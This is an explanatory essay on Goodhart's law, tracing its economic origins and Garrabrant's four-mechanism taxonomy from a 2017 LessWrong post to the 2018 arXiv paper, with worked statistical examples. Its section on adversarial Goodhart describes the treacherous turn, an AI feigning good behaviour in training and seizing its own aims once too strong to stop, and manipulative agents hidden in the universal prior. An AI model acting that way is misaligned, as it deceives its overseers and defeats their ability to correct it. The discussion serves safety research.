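# Four variants of Goodhart's law: how a LessWrong post became a widely cited paper

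## Goodhart's law before the taxonomy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 with the money supply in mind, and people now apply it to school tests, hospital statistics, citation counts and the training of AI systems. In each case, people want something that is hard to measure, so they guide their decisions by a number that used to move with it, then find that the two no longer move together.

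In December 2017 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms in a post on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of very capable AI systems. Three months later he and David Manheim, who had been writing about metrics since 2016, turned the post into a ten-page paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and put it on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers without peer review. LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, opened in 2018 for technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

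### A footnote about the demand for money

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when monetarist economists were attacking its Keynesian outlook. Much of the dispute was over whether national income and interest rates could be used to predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold. Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank had him test this on British data. The results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship, both for a narrow definition of money (M1) and for a broad one that includes interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank then used his work to argue that if the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, the authorities could control money growth through interest rates alone and drop the direct limits on bank lending that they had kept more or less continuously since 1939.

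Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of the paper he gave in 1975, opens with Britain's 1971 change to its system of monetary control and describes the experience since as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Bank lending and broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation for broad money failed within a couple of years of being estimated, while the equation for M1 stayed stable. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart thought the new system itself explained much of the growth. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back on deposit.

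Other developed countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the equation that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He joked about this in a footnote written for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. The footnote is usually quoted as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart quoted himself differently in his 1997 memoir, where a government relies on the regularity and it "will collapse", without the word "tend".

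Goodhart never claimed much for the sentence. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that circulates online and is evidently his, describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The observation was limited because an oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation hit the same economies in 1973 and 1974, and these would be expected to weaken many economic relationships. But the shocks do not explain why the chosen definitions of money fared worst, which is what had caught his attention.

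### From regularities to targets

Most people today know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which is less informative about a student the more everybody expects one. Strathern credited the link with Goodhart to Keith Hoskin, and some readers credit him with the rewording too. They have a case, because Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) had already made the same point in less polished words: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

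The change of wording also changed the claim. Goodhart wrote about a relationship between two quantities, and one can check whether it still holds. Hoskin and Strathern wrote about whether a measure is good, without specifying what it should measure. The word "target" also suggests people under inspection who adapt their behavior to the score. In 1971, the British banks were using a new freedom to compete, not trying to reach a score someone had set, and the Bank's equation stopped holding as a side effect.

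Three related ideas are often called Goodhart's law. One is Campbell's law, which comes from research on whether social programmes work. The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's footnote. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, police departments were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

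The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, concerns forecasting models whose coefficients summarise how people behaved under past policy. A new policy gives people reasons to behave differently, so the old coefficients cannot predict its effects. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, judged this less pessimistic than Goodhart's law because, under Lucas's critique, forecasters can still build a model from relationships that already allow for how rational people will react.

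In the cobra story, British authorities in colonial India offer a reward for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and the country ends up with more snakes than before. Whether this happened is doubtful, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the situation "supposed", so it is safer to treat the story as a parable about incentives than as evidence that incentives fail.

### Choosing by a number and acting on it

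In each of these cases, the person in charge has a goal (low inflation, solved crimes, fewer snakes) that is out of direct reach, and so uses a measurable stand-in, called a proxy or metric. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation, the effort to get as much of the proxy as possible, causes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse.

One can optimise by a proxy in two different ways, and Steele's example about wedding rings helps to separate them. Couples usually buy rings some time before the wedding, so ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, more weakly, with births a year or so later. Suppose a chain of pram shops wants to open where many babies are on the way. The managers look up ring sales in forty towns and rent premises in the towns with the highest figures. This is selection, because they choose among towns as they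 find them, and their choice does not affect why people there buy rings or have children.

Steele imagined a government that wants fewer births and restricts the sale of rings. This is intervention, because the government acts on the variable to set its value. Ring sales fall, but couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the births happen anyway. The managers and the government relied on the same real correlation. It arose because rings and babies both follow from couples' plans, so ring sales can help predict births even though restricting them doesn't prevent births.

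### What selection does without anybody's help

The pram chain can still go wrong, because the town at the top of its list may owe its place to a closing-down sale at the largest jeweller's. Statisticians understood this kind of error, which they call regression to the mean, long before Goodhart. An unusually high reading on an imperfect proxy usually contains some luck, so the goal will on average be less extreme than the reading. In the simplest (linear) case, if proxy and goal have a correlation of *r*, observations *z* standard deviations above average on the proxy will on average be only *r* × *z* standard deviations above average on the goal. With a correlation of 0.6, towns two standard deviations above average in ring sales will on average be about 1.2 above average in births.

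James Smith and Robert Winkler worked out what this means for decisions in "The Optimizer's Curse" (2006). Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each has an estimate that is right on average but carries random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so whoever picks the most promising project should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten projects the figure is about 1.5. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and moving noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the prior expectations are the same, the ranking doesn't change, so the decision-maker makes the same choice but expects less from it.

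The curse is relevant to Goodhart's own evidence. According to *Goodhart's law*, each country tended to choose the definition of money whose relationship with national income had looked most stable until then. The relationship that looks most stable probably does so partly by luck, so we should expect it to deteriorate more than the others even if nobody uses it to control anything. It is hard to tell how much of the pattern this explains, but it seems unlikely to be the main explanation in Britain. The Bank preferred broad money there largely because it could trace the movements of £M3 to their sources in credit. £M3 also went on to behave worse than M1, whereas the end of a lucky run would only have made it behave about as badly as M1.

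Gregory Lewis brought a related point to LessWrong in 2014, in an essay titled "Why the tails come apart". Height helps in basketball, yet many thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player do not play professionally. A plot of two imperfectly correlated quantities forms a rough ellipse, and the point furthest to the right is seldom also the highest. So a person who selects very hard on a proxy will usually get a good result but rarely the best one, even if nobody cheats and nothing about the world changes.

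### One name, several failures

Manheim came to the subject through organisations and policy. In 2016 he wrote two essays for the blog Ribbonfarm, "Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard" and "Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals". He argued that people turn to metrics when they cannot rely on intuition or trust, and when a system is too complicated to grasp as a whole. A simple number leaves out much of that complexity, and the omissions begin to matter once a lot depends on the number. The danger is greatest when an organisation has never decided what it wants, because its members then treat the metric as the goal.

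Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was thinking of AI systems when he combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse in an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He called the combination "Goodhart's Curse". He wrote V for what people truly value and U for the proxy that the system optimises, the same letters that Garrabrant would use. Even if U matches V closely almost everywhere, a powerful search for high values of U will tend to end up where U is too high relative to V, because an error in that direction is one way for an option to score well. A wider search can find larger errors, so a flaw in U that is harmless under weak optimisation may become serious under strong optimisation. Smith and Winkler's correction is hard to apply here because it requires some idea of how the errors are distributed, and it is unclear where that would come from for a formal statement of human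 values.

By 2017, people were using one name for problems with different causes and remedies, and someone who knew only that measures go bad when they become targets could not tell which remedy to try. The managers of the pram chain, who picked a lucky town, can discount their figures or collect another year of sales. More data would not help the government that restricted rings, because it had the correlation right but didn't know why people have children. The officials in the cobra story might understand both snakes and statistics and still pay the breeders, so they have to change the reward or police it. The Bank of England in 1971 would have done best to ask how banks would behave under the new rules, which is roughly Lucas's advice.

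Manheim and Garrabrant remarked that writers had stretched the term "Goodhart's law", perhaps until it became ambiguous, and had done the same to Campbell's law and the Lucas critique. Nobody had originally set out any of the three formally. In *New paper* (2018), MIRI's announcement of their work, Garrabrant wrote that Goodhart's law "is not a single phenomenon" and that he had proposed at least four.

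## December 2017: the forum post and its four mechanisms

Garrabrant posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) on LessWrong on 30 December, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. This was one day before the deadline for an AI alignment prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) were offering $5,000, with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for new work on alignment published online by 31 December.

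Garrabrant proposed that proxies fail in at least four ways when people optimise them. Like Yudkowsky, he wrote V for the goal and U for the proxy. For each mechanism he gave a definition, an abstract model and some examples, then explained how it relates to the others and what one might do about it. The post has a running example from basketball, in which a team wants skilled players (V) and looks at their height (U). A commenter called Unnamed suggested the first two parts of that example.

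### Regressional Goodhart

Anyone who selects options by a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. This is regressional Goodhart, which Garrabrant modelled as U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is noise. When U is high, we should expect V to be lower than U because of regression to the mean.

How much lower depends on the amount of noise. Garrabrant gave no formula, but there is a simple one if V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Suppose we predict V by multiplying U by some number c. With the best choice of c, the error V − cU is uncorrelated with U, since otherwise we could use U to improve the prediction. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because X is independent of V, and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). So the covariance of the error with U is Var(V) − c(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero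 when c = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). Because everything here is normal, an error that is uncorrelated with U is also independent of U, and so it averages zero whatever U is. This gives

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Suppose a coach holds a trial and scores each player in points above or below the average. The score is the player's skill plus luck on the day, and each has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances are equal, so c is one half, and a player who scored 4 has an expected skill of 2 and expected luck of 2. If luck had three times the variance of skill, the same player would have an expected skill of only 1.

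The coach should still prefer the player who scored 4 to one who scored 3. The formula multiplies both scores by the same positive fraction, so their expected skills are 2 and 1.5, and the order doesn't change. He shouldn't be very confident, though, because the higher scorer would be the more skilled player in about 60% of such pairs.

Garrabrant likewise advised choosing the option with the largest proxy value when regressional Goodhart is the only problem. This advice assumes that every score is equally noisy. If the score of 4 came from a short trial with three times the variance in luck, the predicted skill would be 1, and the coach should take the player who scored 3. Later work showed that the advice can also fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution.

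When the proxy and the goal are on different scales, as height and skill are, it makes no sense to say that one overestimates the other. Garrabrant dealt with this by comparing percentiles. A typical person in the top 1% for height will be less skilled than a typical person in the top 1% for skill. In the basketball example, height does help, but the best player, judging by the league's MVP award, was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.

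Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. He placed regression to the mean, the optimizer's curse and Lewis's point about tails under this heading. He also remarked that one could describe people as optimising a proxy whenever they don't do what would best serve their goal. On that reading the category covers nearly every mistake, so it's more useful to limit it to cases where somebody has chosen by a score.

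He suggested several remedies. The first is to find a proxy that correlates more tightly with the goal. If the coach ran a longer trial and cut the variance of luck to a quarter of the variance of skill, a score of 4 would predict a skill of 3.2. Someone who knows how the proxy relates to the goal can also calculate the expected goal, as above, and someone who doesn't can use a second proxy with independent errors. If the coach holds another trial for the players who scored 4 in the original one, they will score 2 on average, because they keep their skill but not their luck. Machine learning developers do the same when they set aside some data to test a model after training.

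### Extremal Goodhart

Garrabrant used the name extremal Goodhart for cases where a proxy correlates with a goal under ordinary conditions, but the correlation may no longer hold when people push the proxy to an extreme value. Unnamed's example was Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11". Wadlow reached that height because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. He would have struggled to play basketball, although a line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary players would have predicted that he'd be a star.

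Garrabrant gave two reasons to expect this. The first was that "patterns tend to break at simple joints". The exceptions to a rule often have something simple in common, and having a very large U is a very simple property. The second was that cases with a very large U are rare, perhaps so rare that V could be low in all of them and the overall correlation would hardly change. A strong correlation is therefore weak evidence about V when U is very large.

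He also gave a mathematical example. Take U and V from a correlated normal distribution, but keep only the points that lie inside a large circle around the origin. The circle stands for a limit on what is possible, and the limit has nothing to do with the correlation. Now draw more and more points and pick the one with the largest U. At first this finds better points on both measures. With enough draws, however, it finds a point at the far right edge of the circle, where V is zero. (Garrabrant wrote the circle as U² + V² < n and put the edge at U = n, but the edge is at √n.)

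Suppose, for example, that U and V each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5. The best prediction of V is then the line V = 0.8U, which meets the circle where U² + 0.64U² = 25, at about U = 3.9 and V = 3.1. Beyond that point the line is outside the circle, and the highest possible V is √(25 − U²).

| Proxy U | V on the line | Highest V inside the circle |
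|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

These figures leave out the spread of V around the line, which has a standard deviation of 0.6 for any given U. The circle starts to cut off the upper part of that spread before the line reaches the edge, so the average V peaks a little earlier and lower, at about 2.7 when U is around 3.65.

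It takes a lot of selection to get past the peak. The best of a thousand points typically has a U of about 3.2 and a V of about 2.5. The best of a billion usually has a V below 2, and it would take trillions of draws to bring V below 1. So in this example a moderate search works well, and its results don't show that a much larger search would do worse. The exact numbers depend on the radius, which is arbitrary here, and in a real case nobody may know where the edge is.

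Garrabrant also uses the example to tell the two kinds apart. If we remove the circle, extremal Goodhart disappears and regressional Goodhart remains. V still falls short of what U would suggest, but it keeps rising with U, so strong optimisation only fails to find the best point, whereas with the circle it makes the result worse. One reader asked whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional, since the ellipse in Lewis's essay looked so much like Garrabrant's example. Garrabrant replied that it wasn't, although one can't completely separate them because regressional Goodhart is always there.

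Lewis had considered both possibilities in *Why the tails come apart*. The extremal kind appears there as "too much of a good thing", as when being taller helps a basketball player up to a point and then starts to reduce their agility. The explanation he illustrates with an ellipse is regressional Goodhart.

The longest disagreement in the comments was about sugar. Garrabrant had written that humans evolved to like sugar because it was correlated with nutrition and survival in an environment where it was scarce, and that people now eat far too much of it. A reader objected that sugar still indicates calories, as it did for our ancestors, who would have benefited from a Twinkie. In this reader's view, the problem is that we evolved an appetite for sugar with no upper limit, even though too much is bad for us. The reader wanted to reserve Goodhart's name for cases in which the proxy stops tracking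 the goal within the familiar range, as when artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without the calories.

Garrabrant answered that this was why he had chosen the example. When sugar was scarce, we learned that it was good for us, and this stopped being true once we became skilled at getting more. He agreed that a mismatch between past data and present conditions is not always a Goodhart effect. It is one if the conditions differ because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone is optimising it. This distinction seems reasonable. If a model of ice cream demand fails in an unusually hot summer, the conditions are new, but nobody's optimisation caused them.

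Another reader suggested the name "Nonlinear Goodhart". People observe most relationships over a narrow range, where almost any smooth curve looks straight, so they assume it will stay straight. A team with data on players between 170 and 200 cm may find that each extra centimetre helps more than the last and still not know what happens at 220. The name fits Wadlow's case well but doesn't fit the circle, where the relationship is perfectly linear until there are no more possible cases.

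The remedy is to choose an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that conditions become very different from those in which people learned to trust the proxy. Garrabrant mentioned two techniques for this, regularization and quantilization. Regularization adds a penalty during training for complicated or extreme solutions. This reduces overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of its training data and does badly on new data. Garrabrant regarded many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart. Quantilization replaces the single best option with a random pick from, say, the top 0.1% of ordinary options. In the example with the circle, such a pick has an average V of about 2.6, which is better than choosing the best of a billion. But people still have to decide where to stop, and the safe stopping point depends on information they don't have.

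### Causal Goodhart

The government that restricted wedding rings to reduce births made a causal mistake, which *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats as a separate category. A proxy may correlate with a goal because the goal causes the proxy or because, as with the rings, a third factor causes both. If someone then raises the proxy by a route that does not involve the goal, the goal will not change.

The basketball example reverses the roles here, making height the goal (V) and skill the proxy (U). Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall and takes up basketball. Height helps cause skill, so the two correlate, but practice raises skill without making anyone taller.

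Garrabrant settled on this version after trying a different one. A reader had proposed a college basketball team in the early 1900s that buys high-heeled shoes for all its players because tall people are better at the game, then finds that they are slower and keep hurting their feet. Garrabrant had thought of almost the same example with stilts, though he wished it were more realistic. The shoe example is a better story, but it doesn't fit his model as well because height really does cause skill. The team's mistake is to raise height in a way that doesn't bring the usual benefits. In the version Garrabrant chose, the goal causes the proxy, as his model requires.

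His test for this category is whether the problem goes away when selection replaces intervention. Picking the best hundred basketball players in a city produces a tall group, while picking a hundred people at random and training them hard produces a group of average height. The other three failures occur under selection too, because noise and extremes affect a selection just as much, and other people can tamper with the pool before anyone selects from it.

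The test also leads to the first remedy, which is to choose among existing options without changing the proxy. Garrabrant's example was choosing an algorithm by how well it does on some test inputs, when the aim is to do well on inputs in general. Choosing an algorithm doesn't affect how it performs, so causal Goodhart cannot occur, though, as a reader pointed out, regressional Goodhart still can. Where people have to act on the proxy, Garrabrant advised using statistical methods to work out what causes what, and checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening.

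This is the least developed part of the post, and Garrabrant more or less admitted it. He noted that people usually avoid crude versions of the error, and that most of the examples he could think of sounded obnoxious, like eating caviar to become rich. A more plausible example was a person who avoids the doctor because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy, but he wasn't sure that such a person really reasons this way. He could think of no good example from AI. He wrote that most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it.

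A commenter offered an example of causal Goodhart based on the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that an AI should maximise complexity. Humans produce most of the relevant complexity in the world today, but they might not in a world that an AI had optimised for it. This is arguably as much a case of extremal Goodhart as of causal Goodhart. In a more ordinary example, satisfied customers open an app more often, and the company builds a system to increase how often they open it. The system could learn to send more notifications, which would make people open the app more without making them any more satisfied. As Garrabrant implied, the company could discover this with an experiment, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

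### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, unlike the previous mechanisms, someone is trying to defeat the proxy. Garrabrant imagined an agent with its own goal, W, which he took to be naturally opposed to V because both depend on the same limited resources. If the agent knows that someone is optimising U in order to get V, it has an incentive to make a high U go with a high W. A high U then no longer goes with a high V.

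Basketball players who hope to turn professional might lie about their height. A team has a limited number of places, and a player who gets one by lying takes it from someone better. Commenters found this the easiest category to illustrate. A commenter called Unnamed proposed a college player who grows his hair so that teams will measure to the top of it. Another quoted a 2003 New York Times article in which a Stanford graduate named Collins recalled telling the university's sports information officer that he wanted to be seven feet tall. Collins said he had been seven feet ever since.

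Garrabrant's main example from AI was the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is too strong to stop. People want a system that does as they wish forever (V), but they can only observe whether it does so in training, when it doesn't have the power to take over (U). A system with a different goal (W) has good reason to behave well in training, because that gets it deployed. Selecting for good behavior in training therefore doesn't distinguish a system that shares people's goals from one that is waiting until it can pursue its own.

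His second example concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some researchers worry that a few of those programs would contain agents, which could predict accurately for a while to gain influence and then use their later predictions to manipulate whoever relied on them. Here V is predicting well forever, U is predicting well so far, and W is whatever the agent wants from the manipulation.

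A coach who has been lied to about a player's height can measure the player, but there is no equally simple check on a system that behaves well because it knows it is in training. The two cases share a structure, but the difference in how hard they are to detect greatly affects what anyone can do about them.

Garrabrant offered no test for adversarial Goodhart as neat as the one for causal Goodhart, but he noted that extremal Goodhart can happen without an adversary. This suggests asking whether the problem would remain if nobody else in the system knew or cared about the proxy. Extremal and adversarial Goodhart can also work together. Few cases have extreme proxy values, and an adversary can manipulate a few cases more easily than all of them, so always picking the highest score makes the adversary's job easier. One reader added an inverse form, in which adversaries influence the choice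 of proxy so that it already suits them.

Garrabrant called adversarial Goodhart "the primary mechanism behind the original Goodhart's Law". That description fits Campbell's police departments better than Goodhart's British banks, which were not trying to reach anybody's score. Manheim similarly wrote in the comments that adversarial Goodhart was the only one of the four that Goodhart might have intended, though he thought the dynamics were more complex than the post described.

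Garrabrant acknowledged that nobody understood much about remedies. One option is to keep the proxy secret, for instance by not telling employees how their employer evaluates them. This might work against ordinary people, but he did not expect it to work against an adversary far more intelligent than its overseers. His other suggestion was to pick a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have little or no control over which option scores highest. He stressed that this was not a good plan but "just all I have".

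Garrabrant explained the idea with a trip to Mars. Suppose someone has a complicated goal that includes going there, and runs a complicated search for a plan. An adversary within the search could propose building a superintelligence that gets the person to Mars and also kills them. If the search looks only for the fastest way to Mars, anything an adversary adds to a plan will probably slow it down, and a plan without the addition will win. But the fastest plan would probably involve acceleration that no human could survive and nanobots that never switch off, so, as he observed, extremal Goodhart would kill the person instead.

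He recommended stopping short of the highest score to guard against extremal Goodhart, but his only idea for dealing with adversaries was to optimise a simple score as hard as possible. Someone who faces both problems cannot follow both pieces of advice, which is a practical reason to keep the categories separate.

### The first readers and the prize

Readers liked the taxonomy more than its presentation. One wished that the post were short enough to hold in working memory and posted a trimmed version that opened with a list of each mechanism's definition, model and basketball example. Garrabrant added the list to the top of the post as a "Quick Reference" section. Another reader noticed that U and V seemed to be swapped in the model of extremal Goodhart, and they are in the right places in the current text. When someone asked for examples that people commonly face, Garrabrant agreed that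 his were not and said that the theory was the main product.

A reader who could feature posts on the site promised to promote the post and expected that other people would often refer to it in their writing. He soon edited one of his own recent comments to link to it.

On 15 January 2018 the post won first prize in the competition. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, reported more than 40 entries and raised the total prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. Garrabrant received $5,000 and five other entrants received $2,000 each. The judges described Goodhart's law as "simple to understand, impossible to forget once learned" and thought a new way of breaking it down was very valuable. MIRI (2018) listed the post among the winners in its January newsletter.

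Garrabrant wrote under the announcement that the post had sat in his drafts for months, about 20 percent written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to write in public, and said that it had led to his later posts.

In the same comments, people discussed whether a blog post can count as serious research. One commenter had not realised that blog posts were eligible and might have entered if he had. Another thought that papers were on average less convenient to read and worse written than posts, and found it strange that the two feel so different. A third pointed out that the paper in which Alan Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence reads much like a blog post. Somebody replied that a paper's prestige may be useful if the paper has been peer reviewed, especially at a selective journal.

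Garrabrant's post had not been peer reviewed, but readers had corrected and improved it in the comments. He wondered there how LessWrong could make such collaboration easier, and said he might be biased because he was unusually better at generating ideas than at writing them up. Manheim had already told him they should talk about formalising some of the material if Manheim's committee ever approved his dissertation. By late March 2018 they had a paper, and in MIRI's announcement Garrabrant credited Manheim with helping to write it up in more detail.

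## March 2018: what the paper kept, cut and added

Manheim and Garrabrant posted the first version of their paper on arXiv on 13 March 2018, about ten weeks after Garrabrant's post. They revised it three times, most recently on 24 February 2019. The paper is ten pages long, and arXiv lists it under artificial intelligence, finance and statistics.

No journal or conference seems to have published Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists it only as an arXiv working paper, so it probably never went through peer review, although a follow-up did.

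Manheim is the first author, although Garrabrant described Manheim's part in MIRI's announcement as helping to write up the taxonomy. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a companion post on LessWrong, Manheim (2018) wrote that the two of them had "formalized and extended the categories Scott proposed". A reader in the LessWrong thread *New Paper Expanding on the Goodhart Taxonomy* was pleased to see good ideas become papers and congratulated Manheim especially. These accounts are compatible. The four categories are Garrabrant's, and Manheim probably did most of the work of turning them into a paper, but nobody recorded who thought of which subcategory.

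MIRI's *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed the result as a new paper, on a separate line from that month's "research write-ups and discussions". The announcement, however, mostly summarized the post. It used Garrabrant's letters U and V and his basketball examples, and mentioned none of the new subcategories.

### What stayed and what went

The paper kept the four names and repeated Garrabrant's definition of regressional Goodhart word for word. It hardly changed the definition of extremal Goodhart, but it rewrote the other two. Causal Goodhart, which in the post meant that acting on a proxy may fail to affect the goal, now means that acting on a system can change how the proxy and the goal are related. (The printed definition has "between the measure and proxy", but these are the same thing, so "proxy" is presumably a mistake for "goal".) Adversarial Goodhart became a heading for several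 cases with their own definitions.

Manheim and Garrabrant also moved extremal Goodhart ahead of causal Goodhart. This order makes sense because regressional and extremal failures need only selection, causal failures need somebody to intervene, and adversarial failures need a second party.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" replaced the post's basketball examples with wind speeds and school tests. It also left out the treacherous turn, the malign programs in the universal prior and the trip to Mars. It kept only a general point about advanced AI, that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, and that AI increases that power.

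The paper helps readers tell the failures apart, but its most important cut was Garrabrant's advice on what to do about each mechanism. Manheim did include some advice in his companion post, where he recommended checking results externally before moving far from familiar conditions, and never optimising a fixed metric without limit.

The paper added some material on economics and public policy. It lists economic regulation and public policy ahead of machine learning among the fields that might benefit, and it calls its main character "the regulator". A long footnote mentions Campbell's law, the Lucas critique and the cobra effect, and explains that the new categories do not match any of them. But the paper includes few actual policies. Its example of a policy failure under extremal Goodhart is a relationship that someone simplified for use as a measure, and it doesn't name the relationship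 or the policy.

### A regulator with a threshold

The paper describes a system as a set S of possible states. Each state s has a goal value G(s), which the regulator cares about but doesn't know well enough to act on, and a metric value M(s), which the regulator can use. The regulator chooses a threshold c and permits a state only if M(s) ≥ c. Raising c shrinks the permitted region, so it applies more selection pressure.

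The post mostly described people looking for the single best option. In the paper, a regulator only rules out options that fail to meet a threshold, which is closer to how licences, safety standards and bank capital rules work. The authors treated the threshold as a convenient simplification. They noted that selection can also make some states more likely without forbidding the rest, as evolution does when each generation descends from the survivors of the previous one.

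Suppose a licensing authority tests drivers, and the scores behave like those in the coach's trial, where skill and luck each had a standard deviation of 2 points. If the authority passes everyone who scores at least 4, about 8% of drivers pass, with averages of 5.3 on the test and 2.6 in skill. The correlation between score and skill is 0.71 among all drivers but about 0.37 among those who pass, because the passing scores lie close together while luck still varies a lot. This is the mildest thing that could count as a Goodhart effect, since a higher score still predicts a better driver.

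Their equation for regressional Goodhart is M = G + normal(μ, σ²), which is Garrabrant's U = V + X with the noise specified as normal. They then describe the metric as unbiased, which is true only if μ, the average of the noise, is zero. If μ were 5, scores would be five points too high on average even before any selection. The slip is harmless here, but a similar one in the model of Campbell's law matters more.

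### Two ways to fail at the extremes

Manheim and Garrabrant divided extremal Goodhart into two subcategories, depending on whether the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at the extremes or people had just approximated it badly.

In model insufficiency, the relationship between metric and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that works where they collected their data and fails elsewhere. The paper's example from machine learning is underfitting, in which someone fits a straight line or a simple curve because the more complicated terms are tiny within the observed range.

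Suppose that s units of fertiliser increase a harvest by G = s − s²/20. An adviser who has only seen trials with up to 2 units could easily conclude that each unit adds one unit of harvest, and use the metric M = s. At 2 units the metric predicts a gain of 2, close to the true gain of 1.8. At 10 units it predicts 10, but the true gain is 5, the most that fertiliser can achieve. At 20 units it predicts 20, and the true gain is zero. A farmer who follows the metric will keep adding fertiliser past 10 units, where each extra unit reduces the harvest.

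The paper's own model for this case is equation 2, M = G(s) + G′(s), but the paper doesn't explain G′. It more likely means the part that the simplification gets wrong, which is s²/20 in the fertiliser example, than a derivative, though a prime often stands for one. On that reading, the equation fits every metric, because one can always call the difference between metric and goal G′. The failure is extremal because G′ is small in the region people have observed and large in the region they select, but the equation doesn't include this condition.

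A change in regime is different because people may have learned the relationship perfectly in the region they observed, but another relationship applies beyond some point. The paper gives two examples with wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the link between measured wind speed and damage changes at the top of the scale. Wind speed also varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

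Equation 3 expresses this as G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above a. The paper does not define x or y. If they are constants, the goal jumps at a, then rises with the metric as before. Suppose a is 20, x is 0 and y is −10. A metric of 20 gives a goal of 20 and a metric of 21 gives 11, but a metric of 31 gives 21, so a regulator who pushed the metric far enough would do better than at the boundary. This might describe a thermometer that is faulty above a certain temperature, but it does not describe Robert Wadlow's height, because growing taller would not have made him a good basketball player.

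The equations add little to the distinction, but it is useful, and it settles a small disagreement from the comments on Garrabrant's post. The reader who proposed the name "Nonlinear Goodhart" was describing model insufficiency, whereas Wadlow's pituitary disorder is better described as a change in regime. Better data from the ordinary range could in principle have shown the fertiliser adviser that the line bends slightly, but no amount of data on healthy players would have revealed what happens to people with Wadlow's condition. However, someone who has only ordinary data may not know which of these problems they will face.

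### Three interventions

So far the regulator has only chosen among states, but an intervention changes what causes what. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator can use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but a large number of them in one area will slow the wind and make the model wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant then describe three kinds of intervention, each with a small diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

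In a shared cause intervention, some factor X causes both the metric and the goal, and the regulator sets X as high as possible. The paper's example is a teacher whose students take two tests. The scores correlate, partly because some students are good at taking tests in general. If the teacher trains everyone in that skill until the students no longer differ in it, one score will predict the other less well.

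If X has a variance of 4, and the metric and the goal each equal X plus an independent error with a variance of 1, their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Once the regulator fixes X at one value for everybody, only the errors still vary, and the correlation falls to zero. But the goal has gone up, because X causes it. So this kind of causal Goodhart can succeed in raising the goal even as the metric stops tracking it. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the outcome need not be worse than if nobody had optimised, although further optimisation by the same metric may do no good. Garrabrant's post had nothing like this.

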